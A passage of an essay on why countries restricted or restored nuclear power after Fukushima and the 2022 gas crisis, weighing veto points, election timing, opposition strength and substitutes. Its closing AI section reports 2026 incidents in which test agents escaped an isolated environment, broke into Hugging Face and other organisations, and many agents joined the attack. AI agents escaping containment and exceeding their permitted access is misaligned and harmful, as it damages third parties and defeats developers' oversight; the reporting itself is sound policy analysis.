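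In 2017, Swiss voters decided on an energy law that parliament had already passed. The right-wing Swiss People's Party had collected signatures to stop the law, using the referendum as a veto point much as Immergut's doctors had, but the public sided with parliament. The 2016 proposal was instead an attempt to go around parliament, which had declined to set closing dates, and the public rejected it. Together, the two votes froze new building and let existing reactors run for as long as the regulator considers them safe. Direct democracy does not seem to favour restrictions in general, since Swiss voters accepted one that caused little immediate disruption but rejected one that would have closed working plants.

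### Germany's closures by order

Merkel's government had the first reactors shut down without waiting for parliament. The federal environment ministry asked the states, which supervise nuclear plants in Germany, to order a three-month shutdown of the seven oldest. An eighth, at Krümmel, was already offline and stayed shut. The ministry relied on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act that lets supervisors stop a plant if it is dangerous or breaks the conditions of its licence. Relying on this clause was awkward because the government had just described its reactors as safe.

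RWE challenged the order to shut down its Biblis plant in the state of Hesse. In February 2013, Hesse's highest administrative court ruled that the order was unlawful because the state had not given RWE a proper hearing or shown that the legal conditions for a shutdown were met. The Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand that December.

By then the ruling could not bring the reactors back, because parliament had withdrawn their right to operate in the summer of 2011. But the order had already changed the default. Before it, stopping the old reactors required a new law. During the three-month shutdown, a politician who wanted to keep them had to argue for restarting them, weeks after the worst nuclear accident in 25 years. A government that can act first and defend itself in court later can at least temporarily avoid veto points that would have slowed it down.

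The Constitutional Court could have been a more serious obstacle, since Tsebelis counts a court as a veto player when it can strike down laws as unconstitutional. In December 2016 it upheld most of the 2011 law, accepting that parliament could respond to the accident, and to the public's changed view of the risk, without new evidence that German reactors were dangerous. However, it required compensation for companies that could no longer generate all the electricity guaranteed by the 2002 phase-out, and for companies that had invested in their plants because they trusted the 2010 extension. It did not make the state pay for the extra operating years that the extension had granted.

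The government and the companies argued over the amount until 2021, when they settled on about €2.43 billion.

| Company | Payment |
| --- | --- |
| Vattenfall | €1.425 billion |
| RWE | €880 million |
| EnBW | €80 million |
| E.ON | €42.5 million |

Vattenfall, which belongs to the Swedish state, also dropped a separate claim before an international arbitration tribunal. The settlement was a single payment, smaller than even the low estimate by Jarvis and colleagues of the phase-out's annual cost to society. It also came ten years after the 2011 decision, so the prospect of paying probably did little to discourage the ministers who made it.

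### What counting leaves out

The number of veto points alone is a poor predictor of what a country will do. According to Tsebelis, veto players only slow down or ease change, and predicting a result also requires knowing what they want and what the current policy is.

The worked example shows that the number of players can be a misleading guide to how hard a policy is to change. Removing the player at 6 would leave all three outcomes the same, because any change that suits the players on both sides also suits anyone between them. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". Adding ten more players between 3 and 9 would not make the policy any harder to change, whereas moving one player from 9 to 7 made a restriction possible.

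Real cases also show that policies can go ahead despite multiple opportunities to block them. Hymans acknowledges that Japan's nuclear programme grew fairly smoothly until the late 1980s, although it had three and then four veto players, because they all wanted it to grow. *Veto Points Revisited* (2021) compares health reforms in Slovakia and Hungary. The Slovak government passed radical changes between 2002 and 2004, while the Hungarian government failed to do so between 2006 and 2008, even though the Slovak opposition had more opportunities to block reform. The article argues that an opposition's ability to use veto points depends on how stable the parties' relations are with each other and with voters.

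Researchers also disagree about whom to count as able to block a decision. Tsebelis concentrates on presidents, legislative chambers and parties. Hymans includes ministries and private companies, and argues that the count should cover one area of policy at a time, since a player who can block a reactor may have no say over pensions. Establishing what these players want is even harder. If researchers infer it from how the players voted, the theory will fit any result, so a fair test needs evidence of what the players wanted before they decided.

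Germany's upper house, which represents the states, shows why the preferences of those who can block a decision matter. Merkel's coalition lost its majority there in 2010, so parties opposed to extending the lives of reactors could have blocked her plan to do so. The government avoided this by claiming that the law did not need the upper house's consent, which several states challenged in the Constitutional Court. A year later, when Merkel wanted to close reactors, the same states did not block her.

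## How soon governments face voters

Merkel's coalition had lost its upper-house majority because of a state election in 2010, and another important state election was due in Baden-Württemberg on 27 March 2011, 16 days after the earthquake in Japan. Britain had no general election due until 2015. If the public soon stops thinking about a disaster, British ministers, unlike Merkel, could wait for that to happen before facing voters.

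### Why the date might matter

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public concern about most American "crises" rises and falls in a regular cycle, which has little to do with whether the problem is getting better or worse. He called this the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. Experts and campaigners know about the problem, but most people don't.
2. A crisis alarms the public, which becomes enthusiastic about solving the problem.
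3. People realise what a solution would cost.
4. Interest declines.
5. The issue enters what Downs called, in a phrase Cahn quotes, "a twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

A government that faces an election during the second stage has to justify any inaction to voters who are still frightened. It can also announce a restriction before anyone has felt its drawbacks. If the election is three years away, ministers can order a safety review and hope that public interest has declined by then.

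*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's model, found that organisational activity on an issue peaks when public concern is highest or just afterwards. But Downs expected the stages to vary in length, so a minister in March 2011 could not have known how long the fear would last. It may last longer where a green party keeps raising the subject, in which case the effect of election timing depends partly on the opposition.

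There is also more general evidence that governments follow public opinion more closely as elections approach. Wratil's *Governing Europe for the people* studied how national governments negotiate and vote on EU laws. On left-right issues, governments responded most to opinion at home when a national election was imminent.

Electoral timing should be easier to test than the other factors because the time between an earthquake and a government's next election is largely a matter of chance. Strong green parties and stagnant nuclear industries tend to occur in the same countries, which makes their effects hard to separate.

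### Germany's decisions in order

Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions*, give most of the dates for Germany's change of policy.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2002 | The phase-out law takes effect |
| October 2010 | The governing parties decide to extend the reactors' lives |
| 11 March 2011 | Earthquake and tsunami in Japan |
| 14 March | The government announces a three-month moratorium |
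| 15 March | The seven oldest reactors shut down temporarily |
| 27 March | Baden-Württemberg votes |
| 15 April | Merkel announces that she will prepare phase-out bills |
| 30 June | Parliament votes to end nuclear power by 2022 |
| September 2013 | Next federal election |

The government of Baden-Württemberg lost the election despite the moratorium. The Christian Democrats fell by 5.2 points to 39.0%, and their coalition partners, the Free Democrats, lost about half their share and finished on 5.3%. The Greens more than doubled their share to 24.2%, just ahead of the Social Democrats on 23.1%. Turnout rose to 66.3%, from a record low of 53.4% in 2006. The state's statistics office, Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg, published these final results in *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Wahl zum 15. Landtag von Baden-Württemberg* (2011).

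The Christian Democrats had governed Baden-Württemberg for 58 years before the 2011 state election. Global Issues' *Fukushima Forces Europe To Rethink Nuclear Energy* (2011) reported that the Greens would now lead the state in coalition with the Social Democrats, the first time they had led any German state. The previous election was five years earlier, so the Greens' gains cannot all be attributed to the Fukushima accident.

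The state election probably explains the speed of the moratorium better than it explains the law. When parliament passed the law on 30 June, Baden-Württemberg had already voted and the next federal election was more than two years away, yet the law went much further than the moratorium. The Bundestag's official roll call, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1* (2011), lists 79 votes against the law. Most came from the Left party, according to *Bundestag beschließt Atomausstieg*, a chronicle by the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt). That party's supporters also disliked nuclear power, so hardly anyone in parliament was still defending the reactors.

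Merkel's party may have learned from the defeat that nuclear power could lose it elections elsewhere. In May 2011, Yurman (2011) wrote in *Post Fukushima, Germany and Italy lead retreat from nuclear energy* that the surge in support for the Greens might force her to abandon the extension of the reactors' operating lives. Germany's 16 states vote on different dates, so a chancellor is rarely far from an election.

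### Votes won and votes saved

Meyer and Schoen tried to work out whether the reversal helped Merkel's party. A policy change can prevent a collapse in support without raising a party's vote share from one election to the next, so they had to estimate how people would have voted if she had kept her old policy.

The researchers used telephone polls and six online surveys of roughly 1,000 people each, from spring 2009 to late summer 2011. One online survey was under way when the accident happened, and they added questions about nuclear power from 14 March. People placed themselves and the parties on a scale from −5 (close every plant immediately) to +5 (build more).

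The average answer about nuclear power fell from −1.0 in mid-2010 to −2.2 in March 2011. Supporters of the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, moved furthest, from +1.5 to −1.3, so Merkel's problem was mainly with her own voters. Green supporters were already so opposed that their answers could not fall much further.

To estimate how many votes this could have lost her, Meyer and Schoen measured how far each voter was from each party on nuclear power. They then calculated how much that distance affected voting intentions, after accounting for the party each voter usually supported and their position between left and right. They used the result to recalculate the votes of Christian Democrat supporters as if these supporters still saw the parties' positions on nuclear power as they had in mid-2010.

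| Christian Democrat supporters predicted to vote for their own party | March 2011 | May–June 2011 | August–September 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the parties' positions as people saw them at the time | 92.9% | 84.7% | 87.3% |
| With the positions people saw in mid-2010 | 82.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

By this estimate, the party would have lost 9 to 14% of its core supporters if it had kept the old policy, and the Greens would have gained most. Meyer and Schoen put the loss at one to two percent of all voting intentions. This looks low, because they also say that core supporters provided about four-fifths of the party's vote. If the party had a third of all voting intentions, losing that many core supporters would lower its share by two to four points. Even a small loss can matter in a close election such as Baden-Württemberg's, where the Greens and Social Democrats together finished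 only three points ahead of the governing parties.

The reversal won almost no new votes. In May 2011, 72% of Germans did not find it credible. About 60% of Christian Democrat supporters believed in it, compared with roughly 12% of opposition supporters.

The estimate may be inaccurate because the online samples were not random, each survey questioned different people, and voting intentions may change more easily than actual votes. But the true loss might have been larger, because the simulation leaves out the campaign the Greens would have fought against a government that still wanted its reactors.

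Meyer and Schoen also could not establish whether Merkel acted to save votes, because she would have got the same benefit if the accident had sincerely changed her mind. But she had an electoral reason to settle the matter early, even with a federal election more than two years away. By the time of that election, people's views on nuclear power no longer affected how they voted.

### Between elections

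Governments can often resist public opinion between elections by saying that voters have given them a mandate. That argument is harder to make after an unexpected disaster, because the parties may not have campaigned on the question. Governments must then choose between following their own preferences and following the public's, as Morales and Bischof describe in *External Shocks and Governmental Responsiveness to Public Opinion*.

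Laura Morales led a research project on how governments make this choice. It ran from 2011 to 2018 and covered more than 20 democracies, according to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The project looked at nuclear policy after Fukushima, internet copyright, genetically modified organisms and financial regulation after the 2008 crash. *Electoral Mandates and Responsiveness*, by Morales, Bernardi and colleagues, compares nuclear policy after Fukushima with policy on internet piracy, which serves as an example of more normal policymaking.

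*Lobbying Works Behind The Scenes But Protests Work Out Front*, a Science 2.0 article published before one of Morales's lectures, reports her view that governments are more likely to yield when polls and protests both clearly show that they will lose votes by ignoring the public. Bernardi and colleagues similarly hypothesize that protest works best when it matches public opinion. Their paper came out of the same project, so the two are not independent evidence.

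If Morales is right, the date of an election matters less than how much support a government expects to lose in it. Ministers might give way three years before an election if they think voters will remember, or ignore opinion polls a month before one if nobody is protesting. A government's last election result could matter too. *The Role of Electoral Mandates in Shaping Government Responsiveness* (Morales, 2019) considers whether governments yield more easily when they won less support or made no clear promise on the issue.

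### Japan and France

Morales also warned that voters' decisions are far more complex than they sometimes appear from opinion polls. Japan's general election of 16 December 2012 is a good example. It was held 21 months after the Fukushima accident, when the public was still paying attention to nuclear power. Scalise (2012), who supports nuclear power, acknowledged in *Hard Choices* that opinion had changed massively.

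The Liberal Democrats, the least hostile to reactors of the main parties, nevertheless won 294 of the 480 seats with about 28% of the party-list vote. Several parties that wanted to end nuclear power competed with one another, and many voters cared more about the economy. Unlike Italy's referendum, an election soon after a disaster does not give the public a separate vote on the technology.

The theory better explains the government that lost. It briefly moved towards a phase-out in September 2012, less than a year before it had to hold an election, but voters did not reward it.

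France held the second round of its local elections on 27 March 2011, the same day Baden-Württemberg voted, but Sarkozy's government closed no reactors. Only departmental council seats were at stake, so Sarkozy had less to fear than Merkel did. He also faced a presidential election in April 2012, however, and he went into it defending the nuclear industry.

The approaching election had more influence on his opponents. In November 2011, the Socialists and Greens made a pact that included the 50% target for nuclear power's share of electricity and the closure of 24 reactors by 2025. In return for the Greens' support, the Socialists agreed not to run against them in a number of constituencies. Hollande, the Socialist candidate, promised to close only one plant during his first term, the two-reactor plant at Fessenheim.

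Hollande won, but the Greens got only part of what the pact had promised. The 50% target became law but did not last. Fessenheim did not close until 2020, three years after he left office, and the other 22 reactor closures never happened. The Socialists had less reason to keep the bargain after the election because they no longer needed the Greens as much.

### The calendar in other countries

If early elections make restrictions more likely, the countries that voted soonest after Fukushima should have restricted nuclear power most. The table lists eleven of the twelve countries compared earlier by the date of their next national election. It omits China, which has no competitive national elections.

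| Country | Next national election | First response to Fukushima |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | October 2011 | Freeze on new building |
| Taiwan | January 2012 | Dated phase-out |
| South Korea | April 2012 | Tighter safety rules |
| France | April 2012 | Tighter safety rules |
| United States | November 2012 | Tighter safety rules |
| Japan | December 2012 | Tighter safety rules |
| Italy | February 2013 | Ban |
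| Germany | September 2013 | Dated phase-out |
| Belgium | May 2014 | Dated phase-out |
| Sweden | September 2014 | Review only |
| Britain | May 2015 | Review only |

The top and bottom of the table fit the theory. Taiwan's president announced his phase-out plan about two months before he stood for re-election, while Sweden and Britain were years from an election and changed little. The middle of the table does not fit, because Italy, Germany and Belgium all restricted nuclear power even though their elections were later than those of four countries that only tightened their safety rules.

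Italy and Germany fit the theory better if votes other than national elections count, since Italy held a referendum in June 2011 and Germany held state elections. Berlusconi thought timing mattered, because he tried to avoid a referendum so soon after the accident. But if these votes count, France's local elections should too, and they didn't lead to a restriction. If researchers choose which elections matter after seeing what each government did, they can make the theory fit almost any country.

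The effect of an early election is also hard to separate from that of strong opposition, because Taiwan and Germany had both. The Netherlands after Chernobyl is a better test. The government faced an election less than four weeks after the accident, and it put off its new reactors even though the anti-nuclear movement was mostly inactive. But most Dutch people with an opinion had opposed nuclear power for years, so the government had reason to worry about voters even without large protests.

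Electoral timing probably predicts when a government will act better than it predicts whether it will. Merkel could have waited for her safety commission's report before closing any reactors, and the election in Baden-Württemberg is a good explanation for why she didn't. Later elections may also help explain why she went so far in June, since a smaller concession would have left the Greens with something to campaign on. Sarkozy also had elections coming, but he had much less reason to fear losing his own voters over nuclear power.

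## Testing the factors together, across countries and over time

Sarkozy had less to fear from his voters than Merkel did, but he also had a larger nuclear industry, fewer substitutes for nuclear power and a weaker anti-nuclear movement. A comparison of France and Germany alone cannot show which of these differences kept French reactors running. Several studies try to separate these factors by comparing more countries or analyzing several factors at once.

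### Parties that change sides

The broadest study is a volume edited by Müller and Thurner, which follows nuclear policy in 16 West European countries over more than 60 years. Its last chapter, *Conclusion. Explaining Nuclear Energy Reversals* (Müller, Thurner and Schulze, 2017), examines why governments changed course. The possible causes come from an earlier chapter, Müller and Thurner's *Understanding Policy Reversals and Policy Stability*. They include protest movements, public opinion, accidents, climate policy, how open a country's electoral and federal systems are, and whether parties mainly want to win votes, hold office or act on principle.

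Müller and colleagues first check these ideas against seven detailed country studies. They then add short histories of the remaining countries, sort all the countries into four groups by how their policies reversed, and finish with a statistical analysis.

They conclude that nuclear policy became an issue over which mainstream parties competed, and that those parties were "remarkably flexible" about their positions when government office was at stake. In their account, experts did not settle the policy on technical grounds, and it was not simply a fight between a pro-growth establishment and the anti-nuclear movement with its Green allies.

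Other work from the same project points the same way. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, another chapter of the volume, argues that neither critical public opinion nor sizeable protest is sufficient for an anti-nuclear change of policy. The project summary, MZES's *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, calls public opinion an important driver but says that politicians kept a great deal of autonomy in the critical decisions. (MZES is a social research centre at the University of Mannheim.)

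Germany fits this well. Merkel's party extended the reactors' lives and within a year decided to phase them out, while the country's industry, grid and constitution stayed the same. The party's leaders were concerned about votes, and they also feared that a pro-nuclear policy would rule out a future coalition with the Greens.

Party competition is limited as an explanation because it is very close to the policy change it is meant to explain. When a governing party changes its position on reactors, policy usually changes too, so we still need to explain why German Christian Democrats stood to gain by switching and British Conservatives did not. A strong green party is a large part of the answer. Müller and colleagues' finding therefore suggests that opposition still matters, mainly by changing what larger parties want, which is close to Bernardi and colleagues' hypothesis about political allies.

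### Looking for combinations

*Policy change in nuclear energy*, a doctoral dissertation finished before Fukushima, uses Qualitative Comparative Analysis (QCA). In QCA, researchers record whether each case has or lacks each condition, then look for combinations that go with the outcome. A statistical model, by contrast, usually estimates how much each factor matters on average. QCA suits a subject where, for example, a movement might succeed only if a political party supports it.

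The dissertation covers eleven cases from the ten West European countries that had produced nuclear power commercially. The five conditions it examines are anti-nuclear mobilisation, allies in political parties, the relationship between industry and the state, a move to a different political arena, and a focusing event. It finds that a shock can start an argument about nuclear power. A shock can also break a deadlock late in a long argument, which the dissertation calls an "I told you so" event. Policy can also change when protest has calmed and established parties have taken up the cause.

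More surprisingly, phase-outs and moratoria were associated with the absence of strong mobilisation. This could mean that protest does not work, or it could result from the order of events. Many protesters go home once politicians have promised what they want, as happened in the Netherlands after Chernobyl, so a count taken when the law passes will miss the pressure that led to it. Germany in 2011 is a clear exception, with mass protests and a phase-out within the same few months.

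### Eight variables in 35 countries

In a draft conference paper, *The Global Political Aftershocks of the Fukushima-Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Bratt (2012) looks beyond Europe and compares five countries he counted as phasing out nuclear power (Japan, Germany, Switzerland, Italy and Belgium) with 30 that were keeping, expanding or starting it. He considers eight variables: the accident's location and severity, public opinion, cost, energy security, the size of the nuclear industry, the strength of the anti-nuclear coalition, and democracy. He gives averages for four of them.

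| Measure | Five phase-out countries | Thirty others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public support for nuclear power, May 2011 | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| Share of electricity from nuclear power, 2011 (energy security) | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| Reactors operating | 14.2 | 11.9 |
| Reactors under construction | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Freedom House rating (1 is most free, 7 least) | 1.1 | 2.7 |

Bratt concludes that energy security, industry size and democracy had little or no influence. All five phase-out countries were democracies, but 11 of the others also had the top rating for freedom. He judges the remaining five variables more influential.

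Some of these conclusions, including the one about industry size, depend on one or two countries. Without Japan, the phase-out group had 29 working reactors in early 2011, or about seven per country, well below the average for the others. That would support the idea that a large industry protects itself. Japan's place in the group is also the most doubtful, because its planned phase-out never took effect. Taiwan, which announced a phase-out in 2011, is missing from the list.

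The opinion gap is just as fragile. Support was 39% in Belgium and 41% in Japan, about the same as the average elsewhere, so the whole gap comes from Germany (21%) and Italy (19%). Mexico, which Bratt counts among the countries that kept nuclear power, had the lowest support, at 18%.

The accident's severity was the same for every country, so it cannot explain the differences. The strength of a country's anti-nuclear coalition is a better candidate. Bratt calls it a good predictor but does not measure it. He relies on the cases of Germany and Japan, and on the lack of significant coalitions in China, India, Russia and South Korea. Much of Japan's movement formed after the accident.

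### Why Britain barely changed course

*Climate policies after Fukushima* (Skea, Lechtenböhmer and Asuka, 2013) compares Britain, Germany and Japan. Only the British government still had an unambiguous commitment to new reactors, although Britain needed nuclear power less than the other two countries did. In 2009, nuclear power supplied 21% of Britain's electricity, against 27% in Germany and 30% in Japan. Britain met about 80% of its energy needs from its own sources, Germany about 40% and Japan less than 20%. British companies could no longer design and build nuclear power stations, so the country also had little stake in making them.

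Skea and colleagues think the main reason is that people in Britain worried less about nuclear risks. In a summer 2011 poll, 36% supported new reactors and 28% opposed them. Earlier research had described the public mood as "reluctant acceptance", meaning that most people would put up with nuclear power alongside renewables as part of a response to climate change. The government presented nuclear power the same way.

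British opponents were also less active. Greenpeace and other environmental groups disliked nuclear power but campaigned mainly against coal and oil. Companies planned to build only at existing nuclear sites, where residents were used to the plants and local members of parliament wanted the jobs. The Liberal Democrats had fought the 2010 election as an anti-nuclear party, but as junior partners in the government, they kept to a coalition agreement that allowed new reactors. Earlier planning reforms had also stopped local inquiries from debating whether Britain needed nuclear power, so opponents had lost one chance to delay it.

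The British government quickly commissioned a review from its chief nuclear inspector, who found no reason to curtail operations at British plants. Skea and colleagues believe this independent review helped prevent a decisive turn in public opinion. They may be right, but Germany's safety commission was also fairly reassuring, and Germany still decided to close its reactors. An official review probably calms the public more when few people are already organised against the technology.

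The comparison uses ten indicators, which Skea and colleagues call their "subjective view". They rate the anti-nuclear movement as strong in Germany, medium in Britain and weak in Japan, and the perceived availability of alternatives as high only in Germany. The share of Germans who expected nuclear power to be a major energy source 30 years later fell from 60% in 1991 to 26% in 2004. On this account, Fukushima hardly changed what Germans thought of reactors, but by 2011 they no longer believed they needed nuclear power.

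Estimates of what replaced Germany's lost nuclear power depend on the comparison used. Skea and colleagues report that extra renewable power made up 60% of the nuclear output Germany lost between 2010 and 2011, and lower net exports made up the rest. Jarvis and colleagues found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost output, but they compared actual events with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running. Much of the new wind and solar power would have arrived anyway, so their comparison doesn't count it as a replacement.

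### Six countries on five factors

The table below scores six countries on the five factors as they stood around March 2011. "Yes" means the factor favoured a restriction. The table illustrates the factors but does not test them, because the scores are judgements made with the outcomes already known.

| Country | Little stake in making reactors | Good substitutes | Strong movement before the accident | Veto points that opponents could use | Important vote within about a year | Restriction in 2011 |
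| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switzerland | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Britain | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Japan | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

The stake factor predicts the wrong outcome for Britain, the early vote does so for France, and veto points do so for Japan. Substitutes and a strong movement each match the outcome in all six countries. Because their columns are identical, the table does not show which one mattered, or whether a movement succeeds only when substitutes exist.

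Small changes to the scoring change which factor fits best. Switzerland and Italy score "yes" on substitutes partly because they were giving up planned reactors, so they had nothing to replace immediately. Britain's new reactors were also only planned. If Britain scores "yes" for the same reason, only the strength of the movement still matches every outcome.

Japan's outcome is debatable too. Counting its idle reactors as a restriction makes veto points the only factor that fits all six countries.

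Japan's "no" on substitutes is also uncertain. Electricity users in the Tokyo area cut their consumption by about 16% in the summer of 2011 and by almost as much the next summer, according to Skea and colleagues. Few people would have counted lower consumption as a substitute in advance.

### Too few countries, and not independent ones

Five yes-or-no factors can combine in 32 ways. The six countries in the table cover only four of these combinations, because Germany, Switzerland and Italy are the same on all five factors. Adding more countries helps, but fewer than 20 are similar enough in wealth and political system to compare. Even if each of the 16 countries in Müller and Thurner's volume had a different combination, half the combinations would have no example. A researcher would have to guess what happens in, for example, a country with a strong movement, a large reactor industry and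 no substitutes.

In real countries, the factors also cluster together because they influence one another. For example, a movement that stops new reactors also shrinks the industry that might have fought a phase-out. Adding more countries with the same combinations of factors would not separate their effects.

Decisions in one country also affect others. The German utilities RWE and E.ON pulled out of a British reactor project in March 2012 while dealing with the phase-out at home. The Japanese company Hitachi, whose domestic market had collapsed, bought their share. Governments may also copy one another, but copying is hard to tell from a similar response to the same news. Switzerland suspended its approvals and Merkel announced her moratorium within three days of the earthquake, which left little time for either to imitate the other.

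Governments that support nuclear power now coordinate more openly. The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* reports that France set up an alliance of pro-nuclear countries in February 2023. It also reports that 15 of the EU's 27 members belong to the alliance, including Italy and Belgium. Their recent policy changes are therefore not fully independent evidence either.

Some restrictions also originated before Fukushima, as in Germany and Belgium. A study that treats these as responses to Fukushima will exaggerate the accident's effect, and may use its five factors to explain decisions that politicians made around 2002.

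### What changed before each reversal

Researchers who study political turning points disagree about whether the outcome of a shock is decided by the conditions before it or by the choices people make afterwards (Cornelisse 2023, *Nuclear disasters as critical junctures*). Another way to test the factors is to compare a country with itself over time. Its geography, constitution and past hardly change in 15 years, so if its policy reverses, something else must have changed.

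Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a second shared shock, this time pushing governments towards nuclear power. Gas became scarce and expensive in Europe, and importers in Asia also had to pay more. The table shows whether the gas crisis, a new government or weaker opposition came before each country's main step in easing its restrictions.

| Country | Step away from restriction | Gas crisis came first | New government came first | Opposition had faded |
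| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belgium | Talks on extending two reactors (2022), repeal of the phase-out (2025) | Yes | Only before the repeal | Greens had left office before the repeal |
| Switzerland | Parliament votes to allow new reactors (2026) | Yes | No | No |
| Italy | Cabinet approves a bill to allow reactors again (2025) | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Taiwan | Parliament allows longer licences (2025) | Yes | New majority in parliament only | Unclear |
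| South Korea | New president drops the phase-out (2022) | Candidates had promised it earlier | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Government backs longer operation and new reactors (2022–23) | Yes | No | Unclear |

**Belgium** reversed its nuclear phase-out in two steps. Its last two working reactors were due to close in 2025, but after the invasion the government began negotiating with Electrabel to run them until 2035, as World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026) reports. Two green parties sat in that government and one held the energy ministry, so the gas crisis was enough to win a partial reversal even from committed opponents of nuclear power. The full reversal required a change of government. A coalition without the Greens took office in February 2025, and parliament repealed the phase-out law that May.

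The nuclear industry does not seem to have driven the Belgian reversal, because the government wants the reactors more than their owner does. Engie, Electrabel's French parent, has been negotiating since April 2026 to sell all seven reactors, five of them closed, to the Belgian state. In November the two sides postponed their deadline a second time over a disagreement about the price. The prime minister has had a law drafted that would let the state expropriate the company, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian government and Engie miss second deadline for nuclear reactor takeover deal*.

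**Switzerland** is the best evidence that a country can change its policy without a new government or a collapse of the opposition. The same parties have shared power throughout, although the energy ministry passed from a Social Democrat to a member of the pro-nuclear People's Party in 2023. ABC Color's *Suiza votará en referéndum si levanta el veto a nuevas centrales nucleares* (2026) attributes the renewed debate to high energy prices and fears of shortages, caused partly by the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026) reports that in June 2026 parliament backed the government's proposal to lift the ban on new plants.

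Swiss opponents then collected more than 125,000 signatures in three months, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss to vote on referendum against new nuclear power plants*. They needed 50,000. The Greens, the Social Democrats, the Green Liberals and about 30 organisations support their campaign. The public will vote on 28 February 2027, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss to vote on nuclear power, foie gras and naturalisation*. Now that the ban is the status quo, the left is using a referendum to try to keep it, the same tool the right-wing People's Party used in 2017 to try to stop it.

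**South Korea** most clearly shows the influence of who governs. The president in 2011 kept his pro-nuclear policy. In 2012, a corruption scandal and the cover-up of a power failure at the Kori 1 reactor damaged trust in the industry, and in 2016 a popular film showed a nuclear accident after an earthquake. Jeremy Gordon, a communications consultant to the energy industry, wrote in 2021 that all seven candidates in the 2017 presidential election had agreed to phase out nuclear power. The winner, Moon Jae-in, cancelled plans for new reactors and scheduled early closures.

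South Korea had a large reactor industry, an export contract in the United Arab Emirates and few energy resources of its own both when it adopted the phase-out and when it ended it, so these factors cannot explain both decisions. Gordon reported in 2021 that candidates for the next election were already promising to support nuclear power again. Yoon Suk-yeol won in March 2022 and dropped the phase-out, so the gas crisis may have helped him but was not the origin of the policy. Moon's party won the presidency back in 2025, but its candidate had campaigned for a mix of nuclear and renewable power. A change of government matters only if the parties disagree about the technology at the time.

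**Taiwan** completed its phase-out despite growing political support for keeping reactors. The Democratic Progressive Party, which had long opposed nuclear power, won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2016 and wrote a 2025 deadline into law. Voters repealed that deadline in a 2018 referendum, but the reactors still closed because the government did not extend their 40-year licences when they expired.

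Taiwan's last nuclear reactor closed because its licence expired, and neither a new majority in parliament nor a majority of referendum voters could quickly reverse the closure. Opposition parties won control of parliament in 2024 and changed the law on 13 May 2025 to allow licences of up to 60 years, but the reactor, at the Maanshan plant, closed four days later. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of those who voted wanted to restart the plant if the regulator found it safe, but the referendum failed because the "yes" votes fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. The state power company then began studying a restart.

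**Japan** already had a pro-nuclear government when the gas crisis began. The Liberal Democrats had returned to power in December 2012, so a change of government cannot explain why policy moved further toward nuclear power in 2022. That August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida said that Japan would restart more reactors and consider building new ones. A 2023 law let reactors run beyond 60 years by not counting time spent offline. The need for local consent continued to delay restarts.

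In **Italy**, public opinion had begun to shift toward nuclear power before the invasion. Gordon cites a 2021 poll, commissioned by a pro-nuclear group, in which a third of Italians would reconsider nuclear power and about as many already supported it. Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government took office in October 2022, during the gas crisis, and in 2025 it approved a bill to allow reactors again. Because the crisis and the change of government came within months of each other, their effects cannot be separated in Italy's case.

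Germany depended heavily on Russian gas but did not reverse its nuclear phase-out. It closed its last three reactors in April 2023, only three and a half months later than planned. The gas crisis alone therefore cannot explain the reversals elsewhere.

The German Greens were the second-largest party in the government and ran the economy ministry, while Belgium's Greens were two small parties in a coalition of seven. That difference favours organised opposition as the explanation. But substitutes could also explain the contrast, because Germany had less nuclear power to replace. Its remaining reactors supplied only about 6% of its electricity in 2022, whereas Belgium still got nearly half of its electricity from nuclear plants.

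By the time the Christian Democrats returned to power in May 2025, German operators were dismantling the reactors. Belgium has a similar problem even though its parliament voted for repeal. Two more Belgian reactors closed in the seven months after the vote, and at most three of the country's seven reactors may be fit to run for longer.

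## How the factors apply to AI, and the incidents of 2026

A nuclear phase-out becomes hard to undo once the reactors are dismantled. With AI, a company's decision to release a model may be hard to undo, because people who have copied the model can keep running it even if a government later restricts it. A government that waits for a disaster before restricting AI may therefore act too late. A weak version of such a disaster occurred in 2026, when AI systems broke into other organisations' computers.

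### What happened in 2026

The incidents involved agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks on their own, such as browsing websites and running programs. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). At the end of July, OpenAI's rival Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. One model's malicious software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity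 tests* (2026).

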